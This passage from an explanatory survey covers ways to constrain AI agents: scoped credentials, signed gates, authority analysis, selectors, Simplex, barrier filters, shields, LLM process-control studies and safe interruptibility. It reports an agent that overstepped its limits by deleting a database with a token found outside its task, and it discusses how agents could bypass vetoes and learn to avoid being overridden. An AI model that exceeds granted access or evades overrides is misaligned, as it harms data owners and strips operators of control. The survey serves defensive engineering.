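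Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was working on an unrelated task when it found an access token, a string that works like a password, in a file on the user's machine. Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF, says that his company had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete storage volumes. Abdelwahab confirms that the token had account-wide scope, the broadest of Railway's four levels of access, and concedes that the platform did not make the choice of level obvious.

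Railway already delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours, during which the owner could undo them, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data, extended the 48-hour delay to the API, and now delays the deletion of backups as well. It also recommends that agents use a newer connection, which uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on disk.

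These four failures were publicised, so they don't show how often agents delete things they should not. The accounts come largely from companies and customers with reasons to blame each other. In all of them, however, the credentials in use allowed far more than the task required.

### A signed decision for every action

One way to make a gate unavoidable is to have the equipment refuse any command without the gate's signature. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes such a system. The system first rewrites each request in a standard form, so that requests that differ only in field order become identical, and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the result. It then applies the rules and permits the action, denies it or defers it to a person. The signed decision contains the hash, the version of the rules and a fingerprint of the system's state. The executor, the component that carries out the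 action, accepts a request only with a matching decision. If the rules are missing or the gate fails, the action does not run.

Fatmi tested a prototype on a single workstation. Half of the decisions took less than 2.24 milliseconds, and 95 per cent took less than 9.61. In 200 trials with a time-out or an activated kill switch, the gate denied or deferred every request. None of 10,000 direct calls to the tools succeeded without a signed decision. When 64 processes sent a million copies of one request, the executor never ran it twice. Preventing duplicates is useful for a command such as "raise the inflow by 5 litres per second", which an agent may send again if the first reply is slow.

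Fatmi reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. Fatmi defines coverage as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid decision, so, read literally, the figure means that about 7 attempts in 10,000 got past the gate. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests, so the test program may have counted some refused attempts as executions. This needs a clearer explanation, because the main claim about the gate is that nothing can bypass it.

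For a reactor's cooling pump, refusing commands whenever the gate fails has the same drawback as refusing them whenever a reading is missing. The design also relies on an executor that checks signatures, and ordinary pumps and cloud platforms do not check them. To use such a gate with existing equipment, an operator must make sure that only the gate holds the credentials the equipment accepts.

### A credential for one action

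The Distributed Trust Framework, which He and Yu propose in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, controls the credentials in this way. The agent has no standing permission to change anything. It submits a request, and if the framework approves, a component called the broker obtains a temporary credential for that one action. The permanent shutdown of a server, mentioned earlier, goes through six steps:

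1. **Normalised request.** A gateway replaces nicknames with exact identifiers and converts the agent's tool call into a standard form, here "terminate" and the server's identifier.
2. **Recorded justification.** The framework records the relevant facts about the server with the rules that apply and an assessment of the risk. He and Yu call this record a "Justification Proof", though it proves nothing in the mathematical sense. It also sets a boundary $B = (\mu, \rho, \tau, \Omega)$, which consists of the permitted action, the resource, the time window and any obligations, such as a condition that the server has no active traffic.
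3. **Decision.** Several evaluators examine the same record and vote to approve or reject the request, and some of them can hold a veto.
4. **Limited credential.** The broker issues a credential whose scope must satisfy $\text{Scope} \preceq B$, which means that it is no broader than the boundary in any of the four respects. For this server, it allows one termination within five minutes.
5. **Re-check.** Just before the call, the broker checks the traffic again and confirms that the command matches the credential.
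6. **Evidence record.** The framework stores the request, the justification, the votes, the credential and the outcome together, and it does so for refused requests as well.

A token limited to one action would have prevented the PocketOS deletion even if the agent had found it, because the token would have covered only a change to one domain and expired within minutes. He and Yu's prototype uses AWS's temporary sessions, but AWS sets a minimum duration of 15 minutes when a program assumes a role. The prototype's five-minute limit therefore has to come from the broker, which can refuse to forward later calls, or from a time condition in the session's policy.

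The prototype stores its evidence in Amazon QLDB, a database that keeps a tamper-evident history of every change. AWS ended support for QLDB on 31 July 2025. He and Yu's paper, dated May 2026, describes the database as if it were still available, though they may have built and tested the prototype before the service closed. Nobody can now reproduce the prototype as described, but the design requires only an append-only record, so a different store could replace QLDB.

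### The test on 10,000 requests

He and Yu tested the prototype on 10,000 synthetic requests in a simulated cloud. Of these, 3,500 were to terminate resources, 4,500 were to change the configuration of a partly failing system, and 2,000 were for break-glass access, the emergency permission that relaxes normal approval. They made 2,400 of the requests unsafe. In 900 of those, dependency information was missing, and in 650 the data was out of date. Another 350 targeted protected resources, 300 were attempts to use an approved credential for a different action or resource, or after it had expired, and in 200 an evaluator returned malformed output.

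They ran the same requests against two baselines. In one, agents had standing credentials and the platform kept ordinary logs. The other checked each request against the rules before carrying it out with the same standing credentials.

| Result | Framework | Standing credentials | Rule check, then standing credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests blocked or escalated | 100% | 0% | 86% |
| Misuse of an approved credential refused | 100% | 0% | 0% |
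| Average resources exposed per approval | 1 | 450 | 450 |
| Decisions that auditors could reconstruct | 99.9% | 23.0% | 58.7% |

The framework rejected or escalated all 350 requests against protected resources. It took 58 milliseconds on average to decide, and 171 milliseconds or less in 99 per cent of cases. This delay is negligible compared with the time it takes to shut down a server, but too long for some power grid controls.

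He and Yu also removed parts of the framework one at a time. With a single evaluator, 61 of the 200 malformed cases would have gone through. Without the limited credential, all 300 attempts to misuse an approval would have worked, because the platform would again have checked only broad standing permissions. This comparison is the most useful result of the test because it separates the effect of a good decision from the effect of enforcing it.

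The rule check's figure of 86 per cent is less clear. The check let through 336 of the 2,400 unsafe requests, which He and Yu attribute to stale data and missing dependencies. But the 2,400 also include 300 attempts to misuse an approval, and the check refused none of them. If the 336 include those 300, the check missed only 36 other requests and caught nearly all the stale and incomplete ones. If He and Yu left the 300 out of the count, the check stopped less than 86 per cent of unsafe requests.

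As He and Yu say themselves, a perfect score in a test like this means that the program enforces the rules its authors gave it. They knew the categories of unsafe request when they built the checks, and the simulation had marked protected resources, so requests against them were easy to recognise. The test does not cover a database like the shop's `orders-archive` with its label missing, where the framework could accurately record a wrong justification and approve it. Even if the 350 requests were a random sample of real ones, a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

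He and Yu also don't report the false veto rate for the 7,600 admissible requests, and a test of a veto should always include both numbers.

### Between the check and the execution

The re-check in step 5 is needed because, with any gate, conditions can change between the approval and the action. Suppose that a server has had no traffic for weeks. At 14:00 the framework reads its traffic as zero and approves its termination, with a credential valid until 14:05. At 14:02 another server fails, and the load balancer, which distributes visitors among the servers, sends the failed server's visitors to the idle one. At 14:04 the agent uses its credential. The approval was correct when the framework gave it, but the termination now cuts off live customers. Checking the traffic again just before the call prevents this.

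Some gap always remains, because the platform needs time to act after the last check. If changes of this kind arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$, the probability of at least one during a gap of length $\Delta$ is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda\Delta}$$

With one such change a day, a four-minute gap carries a risk of about 1 in 360, and a 50-millisecond gap about 1 in 1.7 million. The real risk is probably higher than the average rate implies, because traffic tends to move when servers are failing, which is also when an agent is likely to be making repairs.

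To close the gap completely, the operator has to keep the condition from changing after the check. For the server, that means removing it from the load balancer, waiting for existing connections to finish, confirming that traffic is zero and only then terminating it. The removal needs its own check, because the remaining servers must be able to carry the load. For data in a database, the platform can check and act in one step. The request includes the version number that the gate examined, and the database rejects the change if that version is no longer current.

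Where neither is possible, a delay before the irreversible step limits the damage. Railway's 48-hour delay gives the owner time to notice and undo a wrong deletion, though it does not make one less likely.

### Who can make an action happen

Even when an operator has a gate, narrow credentials and a re-check, the agent may still be able to cause a vetoed action through an update or a recovery procedure. Wu and colleagues' method, authority decomposition, is a systematic search for such routes. It involves working out which groups of parties could cause a particular action, whether or not anyone has authorised them to.

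The analyst first defines the action as an exact change in the system, such as "this database ceases to exist". Next, the analyst groups the components into trust domains. Everything that one party can control through administration, updates, keys or account recovery belongs to a single domain, however many machines it occupies. The analyst then lists every route $w$ by which the action could happen, including routes that begin with a software update, a replaced key or a disabled protection. For each route, $\mathrm{Req}(w)$ is the set of domains that must contribute. The result is the collection of smallest sets:

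$$\mathcal{M} = \min_{\subseteq}\,\{\mathrm{Req}(w) : w \text{ is a feasible route}\}$$

Here $\min_{\subseteq}$ discards any set that contains a smaller set on the list. Each remaining set is a minimal coalition, a group that can cause the action together but not if any member drops out.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a device that signs digital messages. Ordinarily, a client must send a command and a gate must accept it. But an administrator can also install maintenance software and use it to sign messages. The minimal coalitions that can produce a signature are therefore {client, gate} and {administrator}. Even if the gate refused every request from the client, the administrator could still produce a signature alone.

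Counting approvers can be just as misleading. In another of their examples, a payment needs approval from two of three people. If one department can reset all three people's passwords, it can supply both approvals, so the three approvers count as a single domain. Likewise, the shop's rule that two people must approve the deletion of a production database requires two independent decisions only if no single administrator, and no agent with an administrator's rights, can take over both approvers' accounts.

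### From five parties to three

Wu and colleagues also apply the method to a signing device from Havenlon, the company they work for. In the model they analyse, an ordinary signature needs five domains:

- the computer that sends the request
- the user, who signs it
- an online service, which also signs it
- a chip called the Arbiter, which checks both signatures
- a secure chip, which produces the final signature

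The Arbiter identifies the user and the online service by their certificates, files that specify whose signatures to accept. Wu and colleagues found that the computer that sends requests could also replace these certificates, and they found no separate approval for doing so. The Arbiter would then accept signatures from keys that the computer controls. Because the user and the online service would no longer be needed, the minimal coalition would shrink from five domains to three: the computer, the Arbiter and the secure chip.

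The computer still cannot produce a signature alone, because both chips must take part. But the three domains do not make three independent judgements. The Arbiter's check is mechanical, so once the certificates have changed, whether it accepts a request depends on the computer alone. An engineer who tested only whether the request passes through the Arbiter and whether the Arbiter checks signatures correctly would find nothing wrong.

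The finding applies to the source code and design documents that Wu and colleagues examined, and they do not claim it holds for devices in use. It is unfavourable to their employer's design, which makes it more credible than a favourable result would have been.

### When a veto covers every route

A veto covers a route if exercising it makes that route fail. It covers the action as a whole if there is at least one feasible route and the veto covers all of them. With $W$ as the set of feasible routes:

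$$W \neq \varnothing \;\wedge\; \forall w \in W:\; v \text{ blocks } w$$

The first part rules out cases where a veto succeeds only because the action was already impossible. If the tank's pump has no power and no way of getting any, there are no routes to starting it, so any veto trivially covers them all.

A veto must cover the routes to an action, and it must also be independent of the party it restrains. Wu and colleagues give four conditions for this independence, and the databases and locks described earlier provide an example of how each can fail. An agent that can edit the Cedar rules can alter the veto. An agent that can edit the tags and records those rules depend on can supply all the inputs needed for approval. An agent with permission to switch off deletion protection can disable the veto. Before Railway's change, an agent with an API token could bypass the dashboard's 48-hour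 delay.

These failures need different remedies. Adding a second gate to the same route won't stop an agent that can edit the rules of both gates. Even without permission to edit rules, an agent can still act through an unguarded API. Replit restricts direct changes to the production database, but changes can still reach it through publication, so the person who publishes needs a veto over changes to the database's structure.

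The method covers only the routes that the analyst lists. If the list omitted a forgotten maintenance interface or an old token in a configuration file, the calculation would show the veto as stronger than it is. Wu and colleagues tried the method on models, not live systems, and did not record how long the analysis took, so the time needed for a platform with thousands of permissions is unknown. For a few irreversible actions, such as deleting the last backup or disabling the tank's flood protection, the list should be short enough to draw up by hand. The operator then has to repeat the exercise whenever somebody adds an administrator, a recovery account or a new way to install updates.

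## Overriding a controller while it runs

For a one-time command, such as deleting a database, a gate that permits or refuses it is enough. A pump or valve receives a stream of commands, and an override can keep the process running by replacing each unacceptable command from the agent with another.

### Minimum and maximum selectors

A selector is a logic block that receives several proposed values for one valve or motor and passes on the smallest (a MIN-selector) or the largest (a MAX-selector). Plants have used selectors to override controllers for decades, though *Systematic design of active constraint switching using selectors* (Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad, 2020) notes that engineers designed the selectors by intuition and experience.

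*Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) gives the example of a well that feeds oil and gas to a separator. An operator chooses how far to open the feed valve, but opening it too far can pull the well's pressure below 170 bar, which may damage the reservoir. A pressure controller therefore calculates its own valve opening, and a MIN-selector passes on the smaller of the two openings.

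Suppose the operator chooses a valve opening of 80 per cent. While the pressure is ample, the pressure controller's output is 100 per cent and the valve stays at 80. When the pressure falls to 170 bar, the controller's output drops to, say, 60 per cent, and the valve closes to match. The operator can still close the valve to 40 per cent, but cannot open it beyond 60. The same arrangement would work if an AI agent chose the opening instead of the operator.

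A limit that requires a small value needs a MIN-selector, and a limit that requires a large value needs a MAX-selector. If one machine has limits of both kinds, they can conflict. Skogestad's rule is to put the selector for the more important limit last, closest to the equipment.

He illustrates this with a cow barn in winter. The barn's fan normally runs at 50 per cent. Keeping carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million (ppm) takes more ventilation, and keeping the temperature above 5°C takes less. In severe cold, with the heater at full power, Skogestad lets the carbon dioxide exceed 1,000 ppm to keep the barn above freezing, but not 3,000 ppm, which would make the cows sick. Suppose that the four controllers, in order of increasing priority, call for fan speeds of 20, 35, 10 and 25 per cent. The chain then gives

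$$u = \max(\min(\max(\min(50,\,20),\,35),\,10),\,25) = 25$$

The fan runs at 25 per cent to meet the 3,000 ppm limit, and the barn freezes. The order of the rules reflects the owner's priorities here, whereas in Cedar it makes no difference.

Selectors have a side effect called windup. Most industrial controllers add up their error over time and increase their output until the error disappears. If a selector overrides a controller, the controller's error persists and the sum keeps growing. Suppose the level controller of the town's water tank adds 1 litre per second to its command for every minute the water is a metre too low. If the water stays that low during a 30-minute override, the command rises by 30 litres per second, and the pump surges when the override ends. Anti-windup logic prevents this by stopping the sum from growing while another controller is in control. Skogestad specifies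 it for every controller in the barn and warns that measurement noise can make some switching schemes flip rapidly back and forth.

### The Simplex architecture

A selector compares numbers for a single valve. An advanced controller may coordinate dozens of valves, and replacing one of its commands could make the others unsuitable. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha explained in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), replaces all the commands at once. It switches between an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify and a simple controller that engineers have verified. Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

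The switch must act while the simple controller can still save the situation. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the plant safe, and let $F(x,u)$ be all the states that the plant might reach before the next check if it starts in state $x$ and follows the advanced controller's command $u$. The advanced controller keeps control only if

$$F(x,u) \subseteq R$$

Another example is a tank larger than the town's, with a level limit of 10 metres. The agent commands an inflow that would raise the level by 0.30 metres per minute, and users draw enough to lower it by 0.05, so the water rises by 0.25 metres per minute. The simple controller can only close the inlet valve, which takes two minutes, and the designers cautiously assume full flow until the valve is shut. The switch checks the level once a minute.

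If the switch leaves the agent in control at one check and intervenes at the next, the water rises for three minutes after the first check, or 0.75 metres. To keep the water within the 10-metre limit, the switch therefore has to intervene at any check where the level is above 9.25 metres. A switch set at 9.8 metres would trip before the water reached the limit, but the water would still rise to at least 10.3 metres. If users might also stop drawing water, the threshold drops to 9.1 metres.

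Simplex lets an operator use a controller that nobody understands completely, as long as somebody understands the simple one and can calculate $R$. This is easy for a tank. A chemical plant with several simultaneous faults may have no simple controller that can keep it running safely, in which case the fallback is an independent shutdown system.

### A control-barrier filter for the tank

A control-barrier filter also acts before the system reaches the limit, but it changes the agent's command only as much as necessary. Aaron Ames and colleagues developed the modern form in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2017).

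For the 10-metre tank, let $x$ be the level, $u$ the inflow and $d$ the outflow, so that $dx/dt = u - d$. The remaining margin is $h = 10 - x$, and the tank is safe while $h \geq 0$. The filter allows the margin to shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\alpha h$$

Since $dh/dt = d - u$, this becomes a limit on the inflow:

$$u \leq d + \alpha(10 - x)$$

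At a level of 9 metres, with $d = 0.05$ metres per minute and $\alpha = 0.1$ per minute, the limit is $0.05 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.15$ metres per minute. The filter cuts an agent's proposal of 0.30 to 0.15 and leaves a proposal of 0.12 unchanged.

If the agent keeps proposing 0.30, the water rises as fast as the filter permits, and the margin shrinks from 1 metre to $e^{-0.1t}$ metres after $t$ minutes. The margin is 37 centimetres after 10 minutes and 5 centimetres after 30, and it never reaches zero.

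The constant $\alpha$ sets how early the filter intervenes. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it starts to trim a command of 0.30 at 7.5 metres, which slows filling. With $\alpha = 1$, it doesn't intervene until 9.75 metres, which leaves less time to cope with a slow valve.

For one pump and one limit, the filter is a MIN-selector whose constraint controller has the formula above. With several pumps and limits, it has an advantage over a MIN-selector because it solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the permitted combination of commands closest to the agent's.

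The guarantee depends on the measurements. If the level sensor reads 0.5 metres low, the filter calculates with 8.5 metres when the water is really at 9, and allows

$$0.05 + 0.1 \times (10 - 8.5) = 0.20$$

The extra 0.05 metres per minute is small, but the error persists as the tank fills. The filter now steers towards a true level of 10.5 metres, and the water passes the 10-metre limit after 11 minutes. Similarly, if the real outflow is 0.02 metres per minute less than the filter assumes, the level settles 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 metres too high. The remedy is to subtract the largest plausible error from the margin, which leaves some storage unused. With an allowance of 0.5 metres, the filter would again permit only 0.15 metres per minute.

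The filter also works only if slowing or stopping the pump can keep the tank from overflowing. If rainwater enters through another pipe at 0.08 metres per minute while users draw 0.05, the tank overflows even with the pump off, so the plant needs a drain.

### Shields for discrete actions

Many actions have no intermediate values, so a filter cannot scale them down. An agent can only start the spare pump or leave it off, for example. For such choices, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, 2018) proposed a shield that either offers the agent only safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

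The shield has to look more than one step ahead to decide which actions are safe. Suppose a tank holds 100 litres, an open valve adds up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. If the valve opens when the tank contains 97 litres, the first second is safe, but the tank can overflow during the next. The shield therefore has to block the valve from opening when the tank contains more than 94 litres.

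A program finds such limits by working backwards. It starts with $W_0$, the set of all states that break no rule, and repeatedly removes states from which no action is certain to stay inside the set:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\,s \in W_k : \exists a\ \forall s' \in \mathrm{Next}(s,a),\ s' \in W_k\,\}$$

Here $\mathrm{Next}(s,a)$ contains every state that might follow action $a$. When the set stops shrinking, the shield allows an action only if all its possible results lie inside the set. The guarantee is as strong as a barrier filter's and doesn't need a differential equation, but the number of states multiplies with every pump and valve in the model.

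Shields also suit software operations, where nearly all actions are discrete. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) applies a related method to an agent that releases software. Its model has 32 reachable states, and the supervisor permits 30 of them. The model also includes events that the supervisor cannot prevent. If the only actions available to the agent are forbidden, as when it tries to publish during a freeze, it keeps proposing them. The safety rule still holds, but the release is stuck until something outside the agent's control changes.

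### Language-model agents under a selector chain

Researchers have begun to put these mechanisms around language models in process control, and almost all the tests published in 2026 are simulations. In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) replaced each controller in a dairy barn's selector chain with a language-model agent. They gave each agent its own variable, set point, priority and selector type. An orchestrator combines the agents' proposals, using fixed selector rules in one version and a Claude model that runs at a slower pace in another.

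The operator agents ran on Qwen 2.5 7B, a model small enough for a consumer graphics card. They made a decision every five minutes through a four-day scenario with mixed seasons. Each decision came with a written reason for the operators' logbook.

Nogueira and Skogestad argue that the system is safe because the orchestrator resolves every conflict deterministically, whatever the language models produce. The fixed rules determine which proposal wins, but that proposal may still be inadequate. If carbon dioxide reaches 3,500 ppm and the agent responsible calls for only 15 per cent fan speed, the MAX-selector has no higher value to select. An ordinary controller would keep increasing its output until the air improved. A fixed minimum fan speed above 3,000 ppm, added as an input to the last selector, would guard against this failure.

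### Checking a proposal against drawings or a simulation

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways to validate an LLM's proposal before the plant carries it out. A symbolic check compares the proposal with the plant's structure, for example to confirm that the named valve exists. A simulation starts from a copy of the plant's current state and predicts what the action would do.

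The Autonomous Action Execution framework in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) uses symbolic checks. It confines the language model to a monitoring layer that observes the plant and proposes actions, which deterministic programs verify and execute. The verifier reads the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram as a graph. It checks that each device exists and can be moved, and that the action agrees with the device's failure position. It also checks what the action would affect downstream and has a list of forbidden actions for each scenario.

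Schall tested the framework on five synthetic scenarios, three of them based on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark plant. The verifier caught every covered error in 43 crafted proposals. In a separate set of 50 runs, the language model proposed unsafe actions 10 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the scenario, and the verifier caught every invalid proposal in the covered categories. The high rate of unsafe proposals is good evidence that the model needs a verifier. Schall defined the errors that this verifier checks for, so its perfect score is weaker evidence that it works well.

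*Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation check on data from SWaT, an experimental water treatment plant. When the forecasting model TimesFM predicts that the water level in a tank will exceed 1,000 millimetres, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposes three ways to drain it. The system rejects infeasible proposals, estimates the effect of the others and picks the one with the lowest estimated peak. If none improves on doing nothing, it takes no action. The full cycle takes 1.5 to 2.5 seconds.

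Across 15 simulated attacks, the system prevented five breaches, and versions with older forecasting models prevented four and two, but the comparison is misleading because each version counted only the breaches that its own forecast predicted. The system prevented five of the eight breaches that TimesFM predicted, while the version that prevented four had predicted only four. The program also estimates the effect of draining by subtracting the drained water from the forecast in a straight line, so any drain command lowers the forecast level, even if the real valve is stuck. The trials therefore show that the selection procedure runs, but don't establish that it protects a tank.

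### When the substitute command is a bad one

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) gives the most detailed account of an override going wrong. A DeepSeek model proposes purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. A gate tests each proposal by simulating the next 30 minutes from a copy of the column's state and checking the result against nine limits. If the result breaks any limit, the gate substitutes the last target it accepted.

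At one operating point, after a 20 per cent rise in feed, the agent without a gate strayed far from the specification in six of ten runs. It treated the disturbed purity as a new specification and moved its targets along with the drifting column. The gate reduced the 95th percentile of total deviation from the specification over an hour from 11.46 to 0.77.

But the column did not return to specification in any run that Rosenthal checked. Each early step of the drift was safe for the next 30 minutes, so the gate accepted it. By the time the gate intervened, the last target it had accepted was already wrong, and it held the column there. Adding one sentence to the agent's prompt to clarify the target cut the failures from six in ten to none. Although a prompt is a poor veto, this change corrected the agent's misunderstanding, whereas the gate could only limit its effects.

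The gate also intervened far too often. It blocked 590 proposals across 250 runs, most of which used the gate. Of these blocks, 534 happened because the specified purity equaled the upper safety limit, so even the smallest overshoot counted as a violation. In 221 cases, the gate blocked a proposal that matched the specification and then substituted that same specification. In another 51, it blocked the run's first proposal, had no earlier target to substitute, and ended the run. The other 318 blocks corrected proposals that departed from the specification.

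An engineer could avoid these design errors by keeping the target slightly inside the limit and defining a safe default before the agent starts. Rosenthal recommends fixing the margin first. The default should not depend on the agent's earlier proposals.

The study also gives reason to question whether the agent should control the column at all. The agent's error was about a third of a conventional predictive controller's when it moved the column to a new operating point, but about ten times the controller's when it held the column steady against disturbances.

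### Five checks on the same plant

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compares several kinds of check on one simulated plant, a reactor that feeds a distillation column. A language-model agent can change set points and production rate, start spare pumps or operate some auxiliary equipment. Eleven protective interlocks have priority over the agent, which can't change or bypass them. The agent can therefore change a command from the ordinary controllers, and the interlocks can then override the result before it reaches the equipment, which may be faulty.

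Vyas and Mercangöz created 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without an agent, 18 of them ended in a plant stop. They then ran four language models with five kinds of check:

- **None** accepts any command that the interface can carry out.
- **Judge** asks the same language model to review the proposal.
- **Simulation** runs the proposal forward for 30 minutes on an exact copy of the plant, and can choose the best partial remedy if nothing restores normal operation.
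- **Rules** verify that the proposal cites real measurements, addresses a known hazard, stays within the agent's authority and follows the operating procedure.
- **Rules and simulation** add a 30-minute projection to the rules, and reject proposals that break a limit or lose too much margin.

The numbers of plant stops, out of 20, were:

| Model | None | Judge | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
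|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding on new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, on new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, on new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, on new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Even an unchecked agent prevented many stops, mostly by starting a spare pump. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops mean little. The judge had the worst result in two of the five rows, which is a reason not to rely on a model to review its own proposals.

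The rules nearly halved the number of stops for Llama, the smallest model, apparently by getting it to act rather than by blocking bad commands. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the Llama agent did nothing when unchecked but started the spare within two and a half minutes when the rules were in place. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the form the agent had to fill in and the feedback on its mistakes may have guided it to a usable command.

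One scenario shows why checking permitted ranges is not enough. A drum in the column was leaking, and the unchecked GPT-5 nano agent lowered the drum's level set point, which drained it faster. The new set point was within the permitted range, but the plant stopped at about 23 minutes, when it would have run until about 46 minutes without any agent. With the simulation check, the plant produced at a lower rate and put less demand on the drum, which kept it running until the leak ended.

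The simulated clock stopped while the agents and checks ran, so the results overstate how well the slow methods would work in a real plant. After one pump fails, the plant stops in 6.9 minutes if nobody acts. Mistral with the simulation check took an average of 6.75 minutes (405 seconds) per decision, which would leave nine seconds to detect the fault and start the spare. GPT-5 nano with the rules took 28 seconds. The simulation used for the check was also a perfect copy of the plant, which no real operator has.

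In four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, a separate analysis found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. An override cannot help if every available command would break a limit. In that case, the agent should hand over to the operators or let the plant shut down.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's data centres provide a deployed example that predates language-model agents. In 2016 Richard Evans of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Jim Gao, a data-centre engineer at Google, reported that a machine-learning system had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent. The system sent recommendations to operators, who decided whether to apply them.

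In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), Chris Gamble and Gao described a version that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud read thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and discarded low-confidence actions. It checked the remaining actions against the operators' safety limits. The local control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out.

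Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the local system then returned to its ordinary rules. This resembles Simplex, in which an established controller is always ready to take over. Google also kept the agent within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings as a result. The savings grew from about 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent after nine months.

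In 2022 DeepMind and Google reported live trials of a related system, run with the building-controls maker Trane Technologies at two commercial facilities. The trials cut energy use by about 9 and 13 per cent. Gao had by then left to co-found Phaidra, which sells AI control to other data-centre operators. These accounts don't establish whether Google still runs the 2018 system. But they show that direct control with a local fallback worked commercially in 2018, on equipment where a few minutes of poor control usually wasted energy and seldom endangered anyone.

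### Agents that learn from overrides

An agent that continues to learn while it works may learn to avoid being overridden. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analysed this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes in a warehouse. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and takes it indoors. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay inside even on dry days, when its owner would prefer it to fetch the boxes.

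Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, which makes it an override. If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $\pi_o$ the replacement, the agent's actual behaviour in state $s$ is

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \theta I(s)\,\pi_o(a \mid s) + (1 - \theta I(s))\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

where $I(s)$ indicates how strongly the state calls for an interruption and $\theta$ is the probability that a requested interruption takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns the policy that would be best without interruptions.

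Whether it does so depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning, and both estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, they move the estimate towards different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

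The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses the action that follows, including one imposed by an override.

Suppose an agent can fill the town's tank quickly or hold the level steady. Filling earns a reward of 1 and brings the water to 3.9 metres, where the agent's best next action is worth 10. But half the time an operator overrides it there with an action worth 4, so the action taken is worth 7 on average. Holding steady is worth 8 in total. With $\gamma = 0.9$, Q-learning values filling at $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, so the agent keeps filling. Sarsa values filling at $1 + 0.9 \times 7 = 7.3$ on average, so the agent learns to hold the level steady, where operators don't override it.

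Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa can be made safely interruptible by changing its update target to use the action that the agent's own policy would have chosen. The conditions include enough exploration, because an agent that operators override every time never learns what its own action would have earned. In the proof, the probability $\theta$ that an override takes effect therefore approaches 1 only gradually. Failed overrides are unacceptable if the action could flood a town, so an operator would have to supply the missing experience from a simulator.

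Indifference to overrides also has a drawback. If the operator intervened because 3.9 metres is dangerous, and the reward doesn't include that danger, Q-learning will bring the water back to 3.9 metres every time, while Sarsa will learn to stay away. It is better to include the danger in the reward and leave the override out of the learning, since operators also intervene for maintenance or tests unrelated to the agent's choices.

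The proofs cover agents that store a separate value for every state and action. Large neural networks generalise between states, so the guarantee may not hold for them. An agent that finishes learning on a simulator before it controls a plant avoids the problem during operation, if its training did not reward it for escaping overrides.

### Several learners at once

When several agents learn in the same system, overriding one changes what the others experience. Suppose one agent runs the tank's pump and another runs its outlet valve. An operator slows the pump, and the level drops just as the second agent opens the valve a little. The second agent may learn to treat opening the valve as a mistake, even though the operator overrode only the first agent.

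*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) replaces Orseau and Armstrong's definition, which concerns what an agent eventually learns, with two requirements. Overrides must never prevent the agents from exploring, and the expected result of each learning step must not depend on how often overrides occur.

They found sufficient conditions for agents that observe one another's actions. In the example, the valve agent can then associate the lower level with the slower pump. The same conditions are not sufficient for agents that observe only their own actions, which also need a signal that an override is in progress so that they can discard what they observe during it. The signal has to reach the overridden agent and every other agent whose experience the override might affect.

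### Agents that rely on a filter

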